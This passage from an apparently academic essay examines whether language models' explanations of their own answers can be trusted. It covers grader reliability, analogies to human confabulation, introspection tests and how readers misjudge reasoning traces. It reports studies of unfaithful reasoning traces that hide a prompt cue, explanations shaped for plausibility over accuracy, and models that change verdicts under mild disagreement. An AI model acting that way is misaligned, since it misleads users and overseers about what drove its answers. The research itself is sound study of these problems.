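Most large experiments on models also depend on a grader, usually another language model, to interpret each explanation. In Young's test of reasoning traces, the grading method affected both the overall result and the ranking of the models. The share of traces counted as acknowledging the cue was 69.7 percent with Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, 74.4 percent with a search for telltale phrases, and 82.6 percent when that search was combined with a panel of models. Switching from the combined method to Sonnet moved Qwen3.5-27B from first of twelve to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B from ninth to third.

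The methods disagreed most when the cue was a professor's opinion. The combined method and Sonnet gave the same verdict on 56.5 percent of those traces, but graders who often say "yes" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The combined method gave a "yes" label to 97.3 percent of these traces, and Sonnet gave one to 53.9 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 0.973 × 0.539 + 0.027 × 0.461, or about 0.537. Observed agreement was 0.565, so kappa is (0.565 − 0.537)/(1 − 0.537), or about 0.06. A kappa of 0 would mean that they agreed no more often than expected by chance.

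In 883 of the 885 disagreements, only the combined method found an acknowledgment, and in the other 2 only Sonnet did. Young had asked both the panel and Sonnet whether the trace depended on the cue to reach its answer. The difference came mainly from the phrase search, which had already counted any mention of the professor as an acknowledgment before the panel saw the trace.

The trace about chemical properties shows why neither standard is enough. The phrase search counts it as faithful because it mentions the professor, while Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it presents the analysis as independent. If the professor's remark made the difference, Sonnet's verdict is correct. But with a 30 percent chance of B without the remark and an 80 percent chance with it, up to three-eighths of such answers would have been B anyway. In those cases the trace is accurate and Sonnet's verdict is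 wrong, though the text may be identical.

A grader can also get the overall rate nearly right while being wrong about most of the traces it flags. Suppose 120 of 1,000 traces mention the cue, and a grader flags 100 traces, only 40 of them correctly. Its estimate is 10 percent, close to the true 12 percent, because its 60 false alarms offset most of the 80 mentions it missed. But someone who used this grader to decide whether to trust a particular explanation would be misled about 60 of the 100 traces it flagged.

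Young recommends using at least two graders and reporting the range of results. He had no human judgments to compare with the graders' results, and suggests collecting some for a sample of traces. People could help settle how a trace describes the cue, but they could not tell from the trace alone whether the model had relied on it.

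## Does evidence about people justify distrust of models?

Someone reading a chatbot's explanation of its own answer usually can't inspect its activations, so she has to decide from the text how far to believe it. Research on people seems to offer a quick answer, through an argument from analogy:

1. People's reports of what caused their judgments and choices are often theory-driven.
2. Language models produce explanations of their answers in a relevantly similar way.
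3. So a model's explanation deserves no more trust than a well-informed outsider's guess.

### What an outsider's guess is worth

The premise about people is well supported for causes that nobody would offer as a reason, such as the position of a pair of stockings, though even the stockings experiment has critics. Bortolotti mentions a 2014 paper in which Newell and Shanks argue that position did not determine the shoppers' choices. She thinks the shoppers may have confabulated anyway. But if we don't know why they chose as they did, we can't rule out that some of them explained their choices correctly.

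The premise fails for choices between homes and between films, where people reported how much weight they gave each attribute more accurately than paid observers could. Nisbett and Wilson also picked situations in which they expected errors, so their experiments do not show how often people's self-explanations are wrong in daily life.

The conclusion is also milder than it sounds, because outsiders can often guess what influences people's judgments. In Nisbett and Bellows's study, outsiders' guesses about what sways judgments of intelligence were almost exactly right. A user could reasonably believe a model whose explanations were that accurate, but she would be wrong to treat an explanation as independent confirmation of what she had already guessed.

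Suppose she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that her remark about hiking affected the chatbot's recommendation of the mountains. The chatbot then says that it did. Bayes' theorem gives:

New odds = old odds × P(cites hiking | hiking mattered) / P(cites hiking | hiking did not matter)

If the chatbot cites hiking 90 percent of the time whether or not it mattered, the ratio is 1 and she should stay at 60 percent. If it cites hiking 90 percent of the time when it mattered and 30 percent when it didn't, the ratio is 3, and her odds rise from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82 percent. Matton and colleagues found something close to the first case in two GPT models, which consistently cited what the people in a question were doing, whether or not it affected the answer.

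### Can a model explain itself at all?

The premise about models needs more support than a resemblance between human and model explanations. On Nisbett and Wilson's account, people give theory-driven reports because they lack access to the process, have a theory ready and answer anyway. Models' training text contains plenty of theories, and models usually answer. Experiments on shoppers cannot settle how much access models have to their own processes, because that depends on their networks and caches. A human result is a reason to run the corresponding test on a model, but once someone has run it, the model's result matters far more. Turpin and colleagues' results with biased prompts would be grounds for caution even if every shopper had correctly named the stockings' position as an influence on their choice.

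Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, thinks that even the word "rationalization" implies too much self-reflection in models. He argues that when a user asks a model to explain an output, the model runs again and predicts more text. An explanation of the mechanism would refer to the training data, parameters or activations behind the output. If the model cannot consult these, its explanation cannot reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one message does not help, although it may change the answer. Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation," because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to describe.

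He illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that the case could be found in legal databases. The story shows why asking a source again is a poor way to check it. But ChatGPT's answer was about whether the case existed, not how it had produced the citation, so the example concerns factual error more than self-explanation.

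Sarkar's argument depends on the assumption that the model can't consult anything from the earlier computation. Lindsey's experiment with planted words is evidence against this, because changing Claude's earlier activations changed whether it later disowned a word. The assumption is therefore too strong, though it may hold for many of the explanations that users receive. Sarkar also sets a standard that people rarely meet. He concedes that people hardly ever mention psychological or neural mechanisms when they explain themselves, yet their explanations usually serve everyday purposes. A model's explanation such as "You mentioned hiking" doesn't refer to parameters either, but it can still correctly identify what made the model's answer more likely.

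### What counts as introspection

Comșa and Shanahan set a more modest standard, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state to the report. They write "internal" rather than "mental" to avoid implying consciousness. Gemini's correct report of a low temperature meets this standard, but its claim to have read its elephant poem aloud does not.

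In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that this criterion is too broad. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his temperature has caused an accurate report, but he has not introspected. Song and colleagues would count a report as introspective only if it comes from a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

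They also repeated the temperature test with four GPT and Gemini models. Each model wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), then judged whether its own temperature setting was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when it asked for a "factual" one, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models given the prompt and the sentence, and neither group did better than chance.

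This undermines temperature reports as an example of introspection and shows how easily one word in a prompt can determine a self-report. It is weaker evidence about whether a network has access to what it computes, because the software applies the temperature after the network has produced its scores, so we would not expect the network to have direct access to the setting.

The right standard also depends on who is asking. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) define a model as having strict privileged access to information when it can recover that information because its internal states encode it, and an observer who sees only the model's input and output cannot reliably do so. Suppose a model's activations encode that it almost recommended the coast, and the model reports this correctly. A user who sees only the conversation learns something she could not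 have found out for herself. A developer who can read the same fact from the activations with a classifier that needs little compute gains little by asking, so the report might not count as introspection under Song and colleagues' definition.

### Does "confabulation" fit a language model?

In people, sincerity separates confabulation from lying. If models have no beliefs, they can be neither sincere nor insincere, so the premise that they confabulate may seem to fail.

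People who apply the word "confabulation" to models have mostly meant factual errors. A blog post, *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), compares models that invent facts to split-brain patients who invent reasons, and calls the behavior identical. According to *Confabulation* (2024), people came to prefer the term to "hallucination" partly because it does not suggest that models have sensory experiences. The term still likens models to people, which the paper acknowledges is a drawback.

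*Confabulation* also mentions a technical definition under which a model confabulates when its confidence in an output differs from what researchers can read in its internal representation of the truth. A person who said one thing while privately registering another would be closer to lying. Using the word without the conditions that define it can therefore lead a listener to understand the opposite of what is meant.

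Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject calling chatbots' factual errors "confabulation", even as a metaphor. They say a metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, because nobody can say which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other, or because the thing used for comparison is itself unclear. "Life is hell" fails for the last reason, since people disagree about what hell is.

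Models' self-explanations arguably resemble human confabulation more closely than their factual errors do. In both cases, a person or model is asked about its own act, lacks information about the cause and gives a plausible answer. The unclear meaning of "confabulation" is a harder problem, because clinicians and philosophers have used the word for everything from false memories to the reasons shoppers give for their choices.

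*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends a more radical view, that a model's text lacks meaning because no intentions lie behind it. If so, a model that writes "I carried the 1" has not misreported anything. But the paper allows that people can still gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from such text, just as smoke is good evidence of fire without intending anything. For a user deciding what to believe, it matters whether models cite a cause more often when that cause was at work, and she can ask that without deciding whether the model means what it writes.

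Chacón Sartori (2026) takes this functional approach in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. He calls models' ungrounded explanations a "structural analog of confabulation" and makes no claim about inner experience. An explanation counts as grounded if the mechanism it states matches the changes researchers observe.

He asked a model to improve two kinds of system and explain each change it made. When the model tuned the training of a neural network, it had direct measures of what was going wrong, and 90 percent of its explanations matched the observed changes. When it chose settings for a compiler, which turns source code into a program a processor can run, it had only indirect measures. In the compiler task, 72 percent of its changes helped, but only 41 percent of its explanations matched. In one case, it proposed to speed up a program by reducing cache misses, which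 occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.3 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's prediction that reports will be accurate when the true cause is plausible and easy to notice. However, the two tasks differed in other ways, including the number of available settings. The model was also explaining a compiler rather than itself. The result suggests how a model explains a system it can observe only from outside, so it would apply to the model's self-explanations only if the model has no better view of its own processing.

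### Reasons to trust models less than people, and more

When a person explains her own behavior by a general belief about people, the belief is at least about the kind of thing she is. Models learned to explain themselves from human texts, so their explanations may describe people accurately but not models. An adult who says she carried the 1 when adding may well have done so, while Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have added by a method that isn't taught in schools. Human theories should fit models better when the explanation concerns the content of a question, such as which of two job candidates has more experience, because models also learned how to weigh such things from human writing.

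Training may also reward plausible explanations over faithful ones, as Agarwal and colleagues argued. People face some of the same pressure, since listeners prefer a good reason to none. Bortolotti argues that confabulation can benefit the speaker by supporting a sense of being competent and coherent, which helps people pursue their goals. Nobody has shown that a chatbot benefits in this way, and an invented reason may lead its user to make a worse decision.

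In other respects, models are much easier to check than people, and perhaps easier to trust. Researchers can rerun models, alter their internal states and train them on correct explanations. Such training made Qwen3-8B far better at predicting the effect of removing a hint.

These advantages help a user only if someone has tested the same model on a similar kind of question. The results may also go out of date with the next release, as the change in racial bias between GPT-3.5 and its successors showed, whereas a finding about human memory from 1980 probably still holds.

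Evidence about people therefore gives us good reason to doubt certain explanations, especially those that leave out a cause that would sound absurd or embarrassing, but we can't use it to determine how much to trust a particular model. Without tests of that model, it is sensible to start by trusting its explanations as much as an informed outsider's guess, in line with the argument from analogy. Good test results can justify more trust.

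### How readers misjudge explanations

Readers seem to give explanations more credit than this. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources or both. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, right or wrong. People were also more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question when they had an explanation, sources or both.

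Links made people less likely to accept wrong answers. Explanations that contradicted themselves had the same effect, even compared with no explanation. Theta's explanations gave reasons to believe an answer and did not describe how the model had reached it, so the experiment measured the effect of plausibility. Readers may well use the same cues to judge a self-explanation, but self-explanations do not always contain contradictions.

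Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which parts of a reasoning trace mattered. They used traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on 15 simple math problems. They deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, with random sampling switched off. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

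Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed four earlier sentences, exactly one of which was a cause, and hinted at how the later sentence would have changed. People picked the right sentence 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. Neither experience with AI nor extra time made a significant difference. Accuracy was 37.8 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9 percent on Qwen's, which is below chance. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only 10 times.

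An example shows why the task was so hard. In a problem where James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, the trace includes the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters." The cause was an earlier remark, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model would have started planning what to find first. A reader looking for the source of the 60 meters would reasonably not choose that remark, because it affected the order of the reasoning and not the distance. The test can also miss real dependence, because deleting a sentence may change nothing if the same information appears elsewhere.

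Levy and colleagues conclude that models follow very different rules from ours when they use language. But they did not give readers a comparable test on people thinking aloud. Nobody could build one the same way, because an experimenter can't delete one of a person's thoughts and let her continue. The results do show that readers can find a trace easy to follow and still be wrong about which steps led to which.

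Sarkar suggests that when users ask for an explanation, chatbots should say that they cannot explain their own behavior and then give arguments for and against the answer. This is meant to discourage users from mistaking a justification of the answer for its cause. But he offers only indirect evidence that such a warning would work, and the warning would be false for a model whose self-reports had passed good tests.

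### Questioning a model

Research on people also suggests how to ask for an explanation, but not all of the advice applies equally well to models. Psychologists recommend asking soon, because people forget. A model's memory doesn't fade in a comparable way, and the software can rebuild its cache from the conversation a month later, but the text must still be complete. A user should therefore ask before the software removes the reasoning trace or shortens the conversation, and should ask the same model, since many services let people switch.

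With people, it also helps to ask first what they considered and then why they chose as they did. Bortolotti imagines three shoppers who all say they picked a pair of stockings because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed it was the brightest and chose it for that reason. Roberto responded to the pair's position and came up with brightness as a reason afterwards. Swati took "why" as a request for a good reason and gave one. An interviewer who first asked what they had noticed while choosing might tell the three apart.

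A user can similarly ask a chatbot which details it took into account, which of them changed its answer, and how it would justify the answer. She should ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, because each answer will shape the next. But the first question is less useful than it is with people, because a model can list relevant details by rereading the prompt. Asking before the model answers may change the answer, just as stating reasons changed how people solved the Tower of Hanoi.

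Leading questions are at least as dangerous with models as with people. Some of the models in Wu's experiment accepted a false statement about which reply they had preferred, and most changed their verdict when a user mildly disagreed. A question like "Did my remark about hiking influence you?" makes a yes more likely. It is better to ask what influenced the answer and to make clear that "nothing in particular" and "I can't tell" are acceptable replies. Even then, one word can change the result, as "crazy" did in Song and colleagues' test, so it is worth trying several wordings.

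A confident tone deserves little weight, whether the explanation comes from a person or a model. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in Rebouillat and colleagues' experiment, and the lawyers got assurances from ChatGPT that its invented cases were real. A model's tone depends partly on which answers raters preferred during training. It is more informative to check how often a model gives the same explanation when asked repeatedly, but a model can also repeat a common belief very consistently.

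Comparing an explanation with an outsider's guess is easier with models than with people. A user can give the conversation, without the explanation, to another company's model and ask why the first model probably answered as it did. If the two explanations match, both may be right, but the user has learned little from the first that she could not have learned elsewhere. If they differ, the first model may have access to something the second lacks, or it may have made up a less obvious explanation.

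To find out, she has to change the suspected cause. She can delete the remark about hiking, ask for a recommendation in new conversations, and count how often the chatbot picks the mountains with and without the remark. One run of each is not enough. With the usual statistical standards (a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect), the number of runs she needs for each version is at most about:

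n = 3.92/δ²

Here δ is the difference between the two rates. If the remark raises the chance of the mountains from 20 to 45 percent, δ is 0.25 and she needs about 63 runs of each version, which is tedious but possible. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, like many that Arcuschin and colleagues found in hiring decisions, would take more than 4,000 runs of each. An applicant who suspects such a bias has no realistic way to check it, so the company that built or used the model would have to run the test for her.
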